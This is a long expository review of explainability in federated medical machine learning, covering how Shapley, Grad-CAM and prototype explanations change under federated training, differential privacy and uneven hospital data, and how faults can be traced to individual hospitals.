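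Whether lower accuracy causes the changed explanations matters for the claim that federated training in itself makes networks harder to explain. It also matters for the remedy, because if accuracy is the cause, anything that closes the accuracy gap should also make the explanations more alike. A hospital choosing a model might not care about the cause, since it would get the lower accuracy and the changed explanations together.

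Differences between explanations may also be partly due to chance, because two pooled models that start from different random weights can end up relying on different evidence. Saifullah and colleagues acknowledge this as a major limitation of comparing explanations from separately trained models.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured the effect of chance without any federated training. They repeatedly trained a network to recognise oedema (fluid in the lungs) from a set of 77,483 chest X-rays, changing only details that should not matter, such as the order of the training images and the seed (the number that sets the computer's random choices). Its average accuracy stayed between 75% and 76%.

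They then produced explanations for the same test images with Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, and trained a simple classifier to guess which of two models an explanation came from. If the classifier is right in a share M of cases, then

consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

If the explanations are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, so M is 0.5 and consistency is 100%. If the classifier is always right, consistency is 0%. Average consistency was about 33%, which corresponds to a classifier that is right about 83% of the time. Combining several networks into one model did not solve the problem. Consistency was 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model that the researchers tested on handwritten digits. Training a support vector machine leads to a single best solution, so chance has little effect on the result.

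The 33% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. Watson and colleagues scored the classifier on the same explanations it had learned from, which inflates its score. The classifier can also use any consistent difference between two models' explanations, such as slightly brighter values in one corner, even if a radiologist might see no difference between the maps. Even so, the result shows that retraining a pooled model is enough to change its explanations detectably while its accuracy stays the same.

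*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) studied networks that make predictions about students on online courses. Changing the network's seed altered the importance of the inputs a great deal, while changing the explanation tool's seed altered it much less. In the brain scan study, Fasano and colleagues randomly picked the 200 reference scans for their Shapley values. (They picked them from all the sites' training data, which a real federated network could not do.) If the same pattern holds there, the random choice of references explains little of the disagreement, and the random start of the network could explain much more.

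To tell how much federated training changed the explanations, the researchers would need the correlation between explanations from two pooled brain-age models that differ only in their random start. If it were 0.15, the values of 0.10 to 0.20 for evened-out sites would be no worse than ordinary retraining. If it were 0.6, federated training would have changed the explanations considerably. The researchers had only one pooled model, so they could not calculate this correlation.

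Their results hint that chance isn't the only explanation. Some pairs of federated models trained on evened-out sites correlated above 0.5 with each other, so separate training runs can agree much better than 0.2. However, if those runs began from the same initial weights, they would agree more than independent runs do. The evidence for an effect of real differences between sites is stronger. All nine models from real sites had correlations near zero with the pooled model, while all five from evened-out sites had positive ones. But the models from real sites were also mostly less accurate.

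Researchers can control for chance by training each kind of model many times. *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (2026) uses this approach to compare two types of network on eye and dementia scans. The researchers trained the networks from ten random seeds, rescaled the Shapley maps so that each seed counted equally, and added them up before comparing the two types. A federated study could do the same, but it should also report how much the ten models trained on pooled data differ from one another, because adding up their maps hides those differences.

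### Rankings from patient records

Explanations from pooled and federated models have agreed more closely when the models use patient records, though on a looser test. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* describes models for older surgical patients, trained in a simulated network of four centres. For kidney injury, the pooled model relied most on the length of the operation, the patient's fitness for surgery, age, the type of surgery and the surgical department. The same five inputs were repeatedly important in the federated models. The importance of lower-ranked inputs, such as high blood pressure and blood albumin, varied more from centre to centre. In *Manual federated simulation for multiple sclerosis integrating XGBoost algorithm with SHAP explanation*, the pooled and federated models shared the same four most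 influential clinical features, but ranked the remaining features differently.

Two models are more likely to match on a ranking like this than on a map of the brain, because there are few inputs, each has a meaning, and some, such as the length of an operation, would matter in almost any model. The rankings are also averages over many patients, so two models can both rank age above blood pressure overall and still produce quite different explanations for the same patient. A general ranking might be enough for a developer, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs an explanation for that patient.

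*Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records* compares local, pooled and federated models that predict kidney injury and sepsis in intensive care. The researchers trained each model five times on different parts of the data and merged the five rankings of the inputs into one. This reduces the influence of chance in training, although rankings can still hide disagreement about individual patients.

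### How different the sites have to be

The brain-age study compared only two kinds of network, one with real sites and one with evened-out sites, so it can't show how much patients can differ between hospitals before the explanations suffer. Two experiments outside medicine varied the differences between sites in steps. Both divided their images among five simulated sites and used a setting called α to control the division. The sites have broadly similar mixes of images at α = 1 and very uneven mixes at α = 0.1.

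Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, trained a network to detect faked videos of faces. They measured faithfulness with the AOPC, and similarity as the overlap between the brightest fifths of the pooled and federated models' Grad-CAM maps.

| Training | Accuracy | AOPC (higher is better) | Overlap with the pooled model's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 97.3% | 0.069 | – |
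| Federated, α = 1 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.55 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.13 |

The overlap barely changed until the last step, α = 0.1, when it fell sharply. Two maps that each highlight a random fifth of the image would have an overlap of 0.11 on this measure, so the federated model's map was hardly closer to the pooled model's than a random map would be. Tripling the number of training rounds did not increase the overlap.

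But by then the detector had also failed. Five-sixths of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been right about 83% of the time, more often than this model was. Shahid and Mehboob call its explanations misleading, but an AOPC so close to zero more likely means that covering parts of the image hardly changed the model's output. The higher scores at α = 1 and α = 0.5 don't prove that federated training improved the explanations, because AOPC also rises if a model's confidence drops whenever any part of the image is covered. A fair comparison of two models requires a baseline for each in which the parts are covered in random order.

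Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, used the same settings for a network that recognises diseases from photographs of leaves, and found no collapse. At α = 0.1, one of their five sites had images from only 19 of the 38 classes, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% with pooled training to 97.8%. The correlation between the federated and pooled models' Grad-CAM maps was between 0.74 and 0.76, and fell slightly as the sites' data became more different. In both experiments, the explanations held up as long as the model still worked, so there is no single value of α at which they break down.

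These correlations are far higher than those for the brain scans, but the two sets are not directly comparable. A Grad-CAM map is often a grid of only 49 cells, whereas each brain map had about 900,000 points, so two brain maps could highlight the same region and still correlate poorly. The leaf networks also all started from the same pretrained weights, and their accuracy was close to the pooled model's. Some of the agreement may come from the images themselves. When Saini and Manikandan scrambled a network's weights, maps from another method, SmoothGrad, still showed much of the photograph's structure, and maps like that will look alike for any two models.

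Some researchers start federated training from a model already trained on all the pooled data, a flaw that could affect medical studies. *FedXCrop* tested this shortcut in its leaf experiment and got accuracies that do not reflect federated training. The shortcut would probably also make the two models' explanations look too similar, since the federated model would begin as a copy of the pooled one.

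### Noise added for privacy

Differential privacy affected explanations much more than federated averaging did. Saifullah and colleagues found that the noise added in training usually made heatmaps more scattered and less faithful on deletion tests. In the images of artificial skin lesions, where everything relevant is in the centre, the averaged heatmaps from models trained with differential privacy spread into the surroundings. Images of real skin lesions were also more sensitive to the noise than photographs of faces or everyday objects, probably because the diagnosis depends on fine detail.

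Occlusion and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by changing the inputs, lost less smoothness than gradient-based methods. Random fluctuations within an occluded patch tend to cancel out, but occlusion maps still often changed considerably. Combining differential privacy with federated averaging reduced the scatter in many cases, but the explanations were often still less faithful than without the noise. The models with differential privacy were also less accurate, so, as in the brain scan comparison, part of the scatter may come from the network having learned less.

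The damage may be greater at some hospitals than at others. *The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* (De Bosch, Protani and Taiello, 2026) describes a network that outlines brain tumours in 3D scans. The researchers simulated four sites, using the public BraTS scans and data from a real European hospital whose scans were unlike the rest. According to CERN's summary, the noise reduced both accuracy and the quality of explanations much more at hospitals with unusual data, which the researchers call a "heterogeneity amplifier" effect. Under strong noise, Grad-CAM and a version of it for outlining tasks often produced unusable maps, so the team designed a replacement. Unlike the brain-age correlations, this result is about explanations getting worse, not only changing.

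The earlier example of three hospitals suggests why this might happen. A, B and C contributed 0.30, 0.06 and −0.04 to one shared weight. If the noise typically shifts the weight by 0.05, A's contribution is still clear, but C's is hard to distinguish from the noise. If C is the only hospital with a certain kind of patient, the features the model needs for those patients are the most likely to be lost. The cap on each case's influence may make this worse, because unusual cases tend to reach it more often. But a single unusual hospital is weak evidence for a general rule, since it may differ from the others in more than its scans.

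*FedIHRAS*, a system for reading chest X-rays, seems to contradict all this. Serrano, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) trained it with differential privacy and secure aggregation, and report that it kept 99.5% of the pooled model's heatmap overlap. They simulated the four hospitals, using a public dataset for each. These datasets probably differ more realistically than random slices of one collection, but no hospital took part in the training.

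Serrano and colleagues measured how far each model's heatmaps overlapped with areas marked by radiologists, and the 99.5% is the federated model's score divided by the pooled model's. They did not measure the overlap between the two models' heatmaps. If the pooled model's map covered the left half of a diseased area and the federated model's covered the right half, both would get the same score and the ratio would be 100%, although the maps didn't overlap at all. The ratio also doesn't show how well either model's maps matched the radiologists' markings, because a fall from 0.200 to 0.199 and a fall from 0.800 to 0.796 both give 99.5%.

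Noise might do less harm in this system because it was trained on about 612,000 images, and a given amount of noise matters less when there are more cases. But the article is inconsistent about how much noise was added. The privacy budget, ε, is 0.8 in the text and 0.5 in the tables, and a lower ε means stronger privacy and more noise. The average AUC is also reported as 0.911 in one place and 0.878 in another. Until the researchers resolve these discrepancies, the study is weak evidence that explanations survive strong privacy protection.

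## Explanations and interpretable models built without pooling data

A Shapley value compares a patient with reference patients, called *background data*. Fasano and colleagues could draw theirs from all 57 sites, but in a real federated network each hospital holds its own patients' records and cannot share them.

### One patient, three correct explanations

Suppose hospitals A and B have jointly trained a linear risk score for patients with severe infections. The score adds 0.8 points for each unit of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A patient arrives with a lactate of 4. In a linear score, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average.

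| Background patients | Average lactate | Points credited to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (1,000 patients) | 1.5 | 0.8 × (4 − 1.5) = 2.0 |
| Hospital B (3,000 patients) | 3.0 | 0.8 × (4 − 3.0) = 0.8 |
| Both hospitals (4,000 patients) | 2.625 | 0.8 × (4 − 2.625) = 1.1 |

All three credits are correct, but each compares her with different people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that each choice of background data defines a different target value, so the credits at A and B would differ even if both were calculated exactly. A doctor at A who sees 2.0 and a colleague at B who sees 0.8 for the same patient might reasonably conclude that one explanation is wrong.

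The hospitals can get the pooled value of 1.1 without pooling their data by weighting each hospital's credit by its number of patients: (1,000 × 2.0 + 3,000 × 0.8) / 4,000 = 1.1. A plain average of the two credits would give 1.4, which is wrong for each hospital and for the two combined.

The same rule works for a neural network, provided the software fills in absent inputs from background patients. In that case, the v(S) in the Shapley formula is an average:

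v(S) = average over background patients r of f(the patient's values for S, r's values for the rest)

The formula only adds and subtracts these averages with fixed multipliers, so the result is the same whether the software averages over all the background patients first or calculates a Shapley value against each one and then averages those values. *The Explanation Game* (2019) and *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) both prove this for single reference patients. Weighting by hospital does the averaging in two stages, first within each hospital and then across hospitals.

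The earlier readmission model, whose inputs interact, can serve as a check. Suppose, unrealistically, that all the patients lived with family, and that A's 1,000 had no admissions while B's 3,000 had three each. Living alone is credited with 21 points against A's patients and 32 against B's, an average of 29.25 when weighted by patient numbers. In a direct calculation on the pooled patients, living alone raises the average risk by 26.5 points if it is added first and by 32 if it is added second, which also averages 29.25.

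The rule fails if each hospital has adjusted the model to its own patients, because the hospitals are then explaining different models. It also fails for versions of Shapley values that fill in absent inputs only from patients similar to the patient in question. Each hospital's share of these similar patients changes with the inputs considered, so no single weight per hospital is right.

Calculating f also weakens privacy, because it requires combining the patient's values with a background patient's values in one place. Either her hospital sends her record to all the others, or they send their background patients' records to hers.

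Linear scores avoid this, since A and B need to send only their average lactate and their numbers of patients. Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, avoid it too. On the log-odds scale, an input's Shapley value in these models is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height among the background patients. Each hospital can send one average per curve, once, and any hospital can then explain predictions for its own patients without sending their records. Neural networks have no such shortcut, and most of the research tries to find a substitute.

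### Explaining a shared network

The lactate example contradicts Wang's claim in *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (2019) that there is "no special issue" when every party holds the same inputs for different people. Wang's method is for parties that hold different information about the same people, such as a hospital with a patient's blood tests and a pharmacy chain with her prescriptions. It treats all the pharmacy's data as a single input. To calculate how much that input contributed to a prediction, the hospital asks the pharmacy to run its part of the model with either the patient's real prescriptions or reference values, and never sees the prescriptions.

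Wang tested this method on census records with 12 inputs. When Wang hid three and then five of the inputs, the credits for the rest stayed close to those from the full data. In a hospital, the doctor might learn that the prescriptions together added 12 points to the risk, but not which drug was responsible, so she could not notice if the pharmacy had listed another customer's insulin.

When hospitals hold the same inputs for different patients, the simplest way to explain a prediction is to send that patient's record to all of them. *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations* (Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) presents iFLASH, a system that does this. Each site calculates Shapley values against 32 to 40 of its own records, chosen to represent the rest, and returns the values with a faithfulness score. To get this score, the site replaces the inputs one at a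 time with typical values and checks whether those with the largest Shapley values change the model's output most.

Bonsignori and colleagues compared eight ways of combining the sites' answers. The method that generally did best averaged the answers from only the most faithful quarter of the sites, chosen separately for each record. In one test, 12 sites classified dried beans from their measurements. With the data evenly divided, this method had an average rank of 1.6 among 11 methods, and an explainer with access to all the data came last, at 8.6. Bonsignori and colleagues suggest that a site whose records resemble the one being explained can explain it better than an explainer that has to represent all the sites.

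That may be part of the reason, but they used the same faithfulness measure to choose the sites and to grade the results, which favors the winning rule. On the bean data, average faithfulness was also negative for every method, so the inputs with the largest credits tended not to be the ones that mattered most in the test. The rule can also prevent a doctor from comparing credits between patients. If A scored higher for one patient and B for the next, the same lactate of 4 would earn 2.0 points for the first and 0.8 for the second.

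Hospitals can hide their individual credits with secure aggregation. A would submit 1,000 × 2.0 and B 3,000 × 0.8, and the server would see only the total, 4,400, which it would divide by 4,000. Bonsignori and colleagues describe an existing method that encrypts explanations in a similar way but requires much more communication. The other hospitals would still see the patient's record. Another method, FedFCM, avoids that by having the sites jointly work out a set of typical records and send it to the server as background data. But typical records can reveal something about real ones, and using them in place of the real patients changes the target value.

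FastSHAP++ sends neither the patient's record nor any background data. Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, in *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability*, train a network to produce the explanations:

1. The sites jointly train a stand-in network that imitates the shared model but can still give an output when some inputs are hidden.
2. They jointly train an explainer network, which proposes a credit for every input. The program reveals a random set of inputs to the stand-in and checks that their credits add up to the change in its output. If the credits for lactate and age are 1.1 and 0.4, revealing both should raise the output by 1.5. The program adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce the mismatch.
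3. Every site receives a copy of the explainer and uses it on its own patients.

FastSHAP++ was tested on three income and employment datasets divided among about 50 sites. Without noise added for privacy, the federated explainer's five most important inputs overlapped with those of an explainer trained on pooled data by 87%, 77% and 66%. Chance alone would give 29% to 45%, because the datasets have only 11 to 17 inputs. Federated training therefore reproduced the pooled explainer fairly well, but the comparison does not show whether either one matched the exact Shapley values. Durán and Jongsma's objection also applies here, since the doctor would have to trust a second network that she cannot check.

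### Making the sites' explanations agree

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that sites explain the same kind of prediction differently. In its system, xFedAlign, each site trains a small model to imitate the shared network and uses it to list the inputs that matter most for each diagnosis. The site rounds the list, adds a little noise and sends it to the server, which takes the median across sites. In the next round, each site adds a penalty during training if its small model's explanations differ from this consensus.

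The penalty applies only to the small imitating models, not to the network that makes the predictions. This protects the network's accuracy, but it also lets the system make two hospitals' explanations agree without changing the network's predictions for their patients. If hospital A's patients differ from hospital B's in a way that matters, a doctor may need to see the difference between the explanations.

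The penalty's measured effect was modest. On handwritten digits, raising it from zero to its highest setting lowered disagreement between sites by about 14%, while deletion and insertion scores hardly changed. Wasif and colleagues also measured disagreement against each method's own consensus, which favours a method that trains its explanations to match a consensus.

Wasif and colleagues also tested their method on MRI scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, divided very unevenly among eight simulated sites. Disagreement between explanations fell to 0.002, compared with 0.048 when each site produced its explanations alone. Accuracy was 78%, compared with 46% for ordinary federated averaging. Alignment probably did not cause that gain, because it does not change the network that makes the predictions, and the two methods scored about 71% and 72% when the scans were divided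 evenly. The gap more likely reflects unstable training on the unevenly divided data. They caution that aligned explanations may still be unfair or fail to reflect what causes the prediction.

### What an explanation gives away

Hospitals join federated networks expecting their records to stay private, but explanations can reveal some of what the records contain. In the lactate example, anyone who knows the weight of 0.8 and the patient's lactate of 4 can turn A's credit of 2.0 back into A's average, since 4 − 2.0 / 0.8 = 1.5. Someone who knows the weight and the pooled average can work out from a credit of 1.1 that the patient's lactate was 4.

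Explanations can also expose the patients whose data trained the model. In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. If a network was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. A network's outputs tend to be more confident for cases it was trained on, and small changes to the inputs hardly affect a very confident output. Gradient-based explanations for such cases are therefore unusually flat, which an attacker can look for. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that explanations leak membership in this way, and *DeepLeak* (2026) credits them as the first to do so. It also lists later attacks that reconstructed people's private inputs from Shapley values, inferred race and gender, and recovered faces.

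The standard protection is to add noise, and the amount needed depends on how much one patient can change the result. If a hospital limits lactate values to between 1 and 9, replacing one patient among 40 can change the average by at most 8 / 40 = 0.2 and the credit by at most 0.16. With 1,000 patients, the credit can change by at most 0.0064. One common form of differential privacy adds noise whose typical size is the largest possible change divided by the privacy budget, ε.

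| Background patients | Typical noise if one explanation uses a budget of 1 | Typical noise if 100 explanations share it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.64 |

With 40 background patients, about as many as each iFLASH site used, the noise would hide a credit of 2.0 well before the hundredth patient. iFLASH adds no noise and offers no formal privacy guarantee. With a linear score, the hospital could add noise to its average lactate once and reuse the result for every later patient, but a neural network needs a new calculation on the background records for each patient, which uses up more of the privacy budget.

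FastSHAP++ also avoids using more of the training data's privacy budget for each patient it explains, because the sites add the noise while they train its networks. The total budget is the sum of the budgets for the shared model, the stand-in and the explainer. Bonsignori and colleagues gave the first two a budget of 1 each and varied the third from 0.1 to 5. They then measured how well the noisy explainer's ranking of the inputs matched the ranking from a version whose stand-in and explainer were trained without noise.

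| Explainer's budget | Dutch census | US income | US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (most noise) | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 5 (least noise) | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| No noise in the explainer, only in the stand-in | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. On the Dutch data, which had the fewest people, the rankings matched poorly even when only the stand-in had noise, so most of the loss of agreement happened before anyone trained the explainer. Bonsignori and colleagues call the overall trade-off good, but this depends on the amount of data. For hospitals with a few hundred patients each, the Dutch results are probably the closer guide.

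Adding noise only to the finished explanations leaves the model's predictions exactly as accurate. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) does this for a model trained by three simulated institutions. However, the noise protects only the explanations. Every hospital in a federated network also holds a copy of the model, which can itself reveal whether a patient's record was used in training.

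### Trees, rules and curves

Hospitals could avoid much of this by training a model that needs no separate explainer, such as a decision tree. Federated averaging does not suit decision trees, because hospital A's tree may first split patients by oxygen saturation and hospital B's by age, and the two splits cannot be sensibly averaged. But hospitals can build a single tree together by exchanging counts for questions the server proposes, such as "Is oxygen saturation below 92%?"

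| | Below 92% | 92% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 patients, 20 deaths | 900 patients, 18 deaths |
| Hospital B | 600 patients, 90 deaths | 2,400 patients, 48 deaths |
| Total | 700 patients, 110 deaths | 3,300 patients, 66 deaths |

The totals are the same as those from the pooled records, so if the server compares all its candidate questions this way, it will choose the same ones and build an identical tree. Federated averaging does not guarantee a match with the pooled model. However, counts shrink further down the tree, and a single death among patients over 90 with very low oxygen could identify someone. Secure aggregation reduces this risk.

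Other researchers let each site write its own rules and merge them afterwards. In GLOR-FLEX, a system Bonsignori and colleagues describe, each site fits a small tree to the shared black box and sends its rules to the server with some synthetic data. The result is still a post-hoc explanation, since the black box makes the predictions. In another system, the server decides whether to join the sites' rules with "and" or "or". If site A's rule is "oxygen below 92%" and site B's is "lactate above 3", "and" would flag only patients who meet both conditions, while "or" would flag everyone who meets either.

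Additive models suit federated averaging better than neural networks do. Each curve can be stored as a list of heights, such as one for each age band. If the hospitals agree on the bands, the third height means the same thing everywhere, so averaging the lists does not mix values with different meanings. The curves also show where hospitals disagree. Suppose hospital A sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care and its model learns a weight of −0.4 for asthma, while hospital B does not and its model learns +0.2. If A has a quarter of the patients, the shared weight is 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05, which looks harmless but describes neither hospital. Comparing the two weights before averaging would let a doctor ask why asthma seems to protect patients at A.

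Wasif and colleagues measured how much accuracy a very simple interpretable model loses compared with a neural network trained by federated averaging. They called this baseline Fed-XAI, after a 2022 project on federated interpretable models. It has one set of weights for each class, and the weights serve as the explanation. The table gives the accuracy of both models.

| Task | Evenly divided data: readable model / network | Very uneven data: readable model / network |
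|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 83.0% / 84.5% | 79.0% / 79.7% |
| Topic of a news article | 72.2% / 73.9% | 59.3% / 70.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.4% / 98.6% | 44.9% / 93.0% |
| Alzheimer's disease from MRI | 50.0% / 72.1% | 35.7% / 46.4% |

The interpretable model lost little accuracy on records, as in the clinical comparisons that used pooled data. It did badly on images, and its 50% accuracy on the MRI scans is no better than guessing. Uneven data across sites widened the accuracy gap on digits and news articles but not on census records. These figures are for the simplest kind of interpretable model and do not apply to designs made for images, such as prototype networks.

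### Prototypes that expose a biased hospital

In *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning*, Naumova, Devos and colleagues (2024) trained prototype networks across four simulated hospitals, using chest X-rays from Stanford. After each round of local training, the server averages the hospitals' prototypes, which are lists of 128 numbers, and sends them back. Each hospital then searches its own X-rays for the patch that best matches each shared prototype. These patches help its staff see what the shared network detects without seeing other hospitals' X-rays.

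When no hospital had a bias, the method lost little accuracy compared with pooled training. For an enlarged heart, balanced accuracy was 74.5% with pooled training, 74.1% with federated training and 71.6% when hospitals trained alone. For fluid around the lungs, the figures were 76.0%, 74.1% and 70.7%. This was an easy test because the four hospitals had similar shares of a single collection.

In their first shortcut experiment, Naumova and colleagues added a small red emoji to all of one hospital's X-rays of enlarged hearts. That hospital's network classified its own X-rays perfectly but did no better than guessing on the other hospitals' X-rays. Its local prototypes matched the emoji, while the shared prototypes still matched the heart. Staff who compared the two would see that their network had learned something the others had not.

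The second experiment replaced the hospital's X-rays of fluid around the lungs with X-rays showing chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to remove the fluid. This shortcut is realistic because hospitals often take an X-ray to check the drain's position. The shared prototypes moved to the upper chest, where the drains were, instead of the bottom of the lungs, where the fluid collects. This time the unbiased hospitals could see the problem most clearly, because their own prototypes still matched the right place.

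Unlike an accuracy figure, the comparison shows what went wrong. However, accuracy would have revealed a problem in both experiments, since the shared model's accuracy fell to 56% on the unbiased hospitals' X-rays of hearts and to 50% on their X-rays of fluid. A milder bias that leaves accuracy almost unchanged would be a more useful test. The comparison also has a limit, since an unbiased hospital can learn that some hospital supplied X-rays with drains, but not which one.

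In another version, hospitals protected privacy by sharing only the prototypes and the final layer, which gives an attacker less information. Balanced accuracy when no bias was present dropped to about 64%. Each hospital's shared and local prototypes also looked much more alike, which made bias harder to find.

### Invented patients in place of real ones

Radiologists often explain a diagnosis by pointing to similar past cases, but in a federated network most of those cases are in other hospitals. Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning*, used synthetic X-rays in place of those cases. They treated three public X-ray collections as hospitals, trained a shared network to detect fluid around the lungs, and trained an image generator on each collection. For a new patient, the system finds the three synthetic X-rays from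 each hospital whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the patient's X-ray.

They tested this with five X-rays and one radiologist, who ranked the nine synthetic images for each X-ray by how closely they matched its disease severity. In all five cases, the network's rankings agreed with the radiologist's better than the rankings from a standard measure of image similarity. The radiologist did not realise the images were synthetic and judged their quality to be similar to that of X-rays from local hospitals.

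That realism is also a risk, because a doctor could mistake nine synthetic X-rays for nine earlier patients and be more confident than the evidence allows. Unlike a real past case, a synthetic one has no outcome, such as whether a later scan confirmed the fluid. The generators also had no privacy protection, so they might closely reproduce a real patient's X-ray. Latorre and colleagues say future work should fix this.

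The shared network was trained with differential privacy, which adds noise, and was less accurate than a network trained on pooled data without noise. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.716, against 0.857 for the pooled network. On X-rays from a fourth collection, the scores were 0.781 and 0.864. The comparison does not separate the effect of the noise from that of federated training.

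### What a simple model gives up in a federation

Wichmann and colleagues' study of 21 Brazilian hospitals offers the most direct evidence from patient records on how simple and complex models compare in the same federation. Their models predicted death from COVID-19 from 22 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood counts. Compared with local training, federated training raised AUC by an average of 0.0599 for the small neural network but only 0.0018 for logistic regression, which improved at 9 of the 21 hospitals.

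The likely reason is the number of weights. Logistic regression has 23 to learn here, and a few hundred patients are often enough for that. The neural network has nearly 700, so it benefits much more from training on other hospitals' patients.

These gains shifted the gap between the two models by about 0.058 in the neural network's favour. Choosing logistic regression over this network therefore sacrifices more performance, or gains less, in a federation than at a single hospital. The gains do not show which model was better. If logistic regression scored 0.80 at a typical hospital and the neural network 0.72, the network would still be behind after federated training, at 0.78.

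A hospital satisfied with logistic regression has little reason to join a federation for this task. It could train the model on its own patients' data, read every weight and check every training record, avoiding both inference opacity and federation opacity. At the two largest hospitals, the locally trained logistic regression and neural network did slightly better than the federated versions.

At the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients, federated training raised the neural network's AUC by 0.35. The researchers tested on a fifth of each hospital's patients, about 17 people at this one, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.62. At another hospital, the shared neural network's AUC was 0.09 lower than that of the hospital's own network. Every hospital would need to test the shared model on its own patients before using it. This is harder for small hospitals, which most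 need the help but have the fewest patients for testing.

Wichmann and colleagues also combined decision trees from all the hospitals into one random forest of 550 trees, with each hospital contributing in proportion to its size. The smallest would have supplied about three trees. The forest gained 0.053 on average and improved results at 16 of the 21 hospitals, making it the steadiest of the three methods, but it is also a black box.

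The study did not include an additive model, the kind that matched black boxes on Caruana's pooled records. An additive model has to learn the shape of every curve, so it would probably gain more from other hospitals' patients than logistic regression does. Some of the 0.058 may therefore come from restricting the model to straight lines, which interpretability does not require.

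## Tracing a fault to a hospital in a federated network

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have trained a shared network to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and doctors at A notice that it misses small collapses. It misses them because staff at C labelled small collapses as normal in their training images. Nobody at A has seen those images, and the staff at C don't know that anything is wrong.

If one developer held all the images, an auditor could probably find the cause within days. She would gather the missed cases, see that the collapses were small, and search the training data for similar X-rays labelled "normal". A radiologist would reread those and find that most of the wrong labels came from C. The auditor would also test the network separately by sex, age, race and make of scanner, and compare the three hospitals' images directly for differences that nobody had thought to measure.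 Then she would retrain the network without C's images. If the new network found the small collapses, she could be fairly sure that C's labels had caused the misses.

In a federated network, other people have to do most of this work, and some of it is impossible. The table shows who can carry out each step.

| Audit step | Pooled data | Federated, server sees each update | Federated with secure aggregation |
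|---|---|---|---|
| Read suspect images again | Auditor | Staff at each hospital | Staff at each hospital |
| Test by sex, age, race or scanner | Auditor | Each hospital, which sends its results | Each hospital, which sends its results |
| Lay different hospitals' images side by side | Auditor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Leave out one hospital's latest update | Not needed | Server | Only that hospital |
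| Retrain without one hospital | Auditor | All the other hospitals together | All the other hospitals together |

Rereading the images is less reliable when C's own staff do it, because they may apply the same standard and make the same mistake. The network could instead ask every hospital to label the same set of public X-rays, which would expose C's habit without moving any patient's record. *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, a 2026 study of federated health networks, describes systems that let researchers search the records at every site as if they were one database. An auditor could use such a system to compare the share of X-rays each hospital had labelled as collapsed lungs. A low share at C would be a clue, though C might treat healthier patients.

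### Leaving out hospital C

In the earlier example, A, B and C had 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, and local training gave one weight the values 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The average was 0.32. If the server has kept each hospital's update, it can average again without C:

(6,000 × 0.5 + 3,000 × 0.2) / 9,000 = 0.40

The server repeats this for every other weight and sends the new network to A, which runs it on the X-rays where the shared network missed collapses. If the new network finds them, C's update probably contributed to the fault.

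This removes only C's latest update. A and B reached 0.5 and 0.2 by training from shared weights that C had helped set in every earlier round, so C's wrong labels still affect the 0.40. To remove them completely, A and B have to train again from the beginning without C. EXAM, the COVID-19 model, took 200 rounds, so leaving out each of its 20 institutes in turn would have taken 4,000 rounds. Even that could miss a mistake that two hospitals shared, because the model would still learn it from one hospital's data when the other was left out. Trying every combination of 20 institutes would take more than a million training runs.

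An improvement at A would not prove that C's labels were wrong either. If many of C's patients had scarred lungs, in which a small collapse looks different, leaving them out of training might also help the network at A. The network would then do worse for C's patients.

### Why hidden updates also hide faults

Secure aggregation prevents the server from leaving out C's update. The secret numbers that each pair of hospitals adds and subtracts cancel out, so from contributions of 0.30, 0.06 and −0.04 the server learns only the total, 0.32. If a fault changes C's contribution from −0.04 to −0.40, the total drops to −0.04, and the server can see that something has changed. But the total would be the same if C had sent its usual update and A's contribution had fallen from 0.30 to −0.06. The server can't use C's masked figure to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't know the secret numbers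 in it.

Tracing a fault to a hospital requires the same subtraction as spying on it, so a better audit tool would not remove the privacy risk. Subtracting the total for A and B from the total for all three hospitals gives C's contribution, 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04. Anyone who can isolate C's effect on the weights therefore has C's update, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct some of C's X-rays from it.

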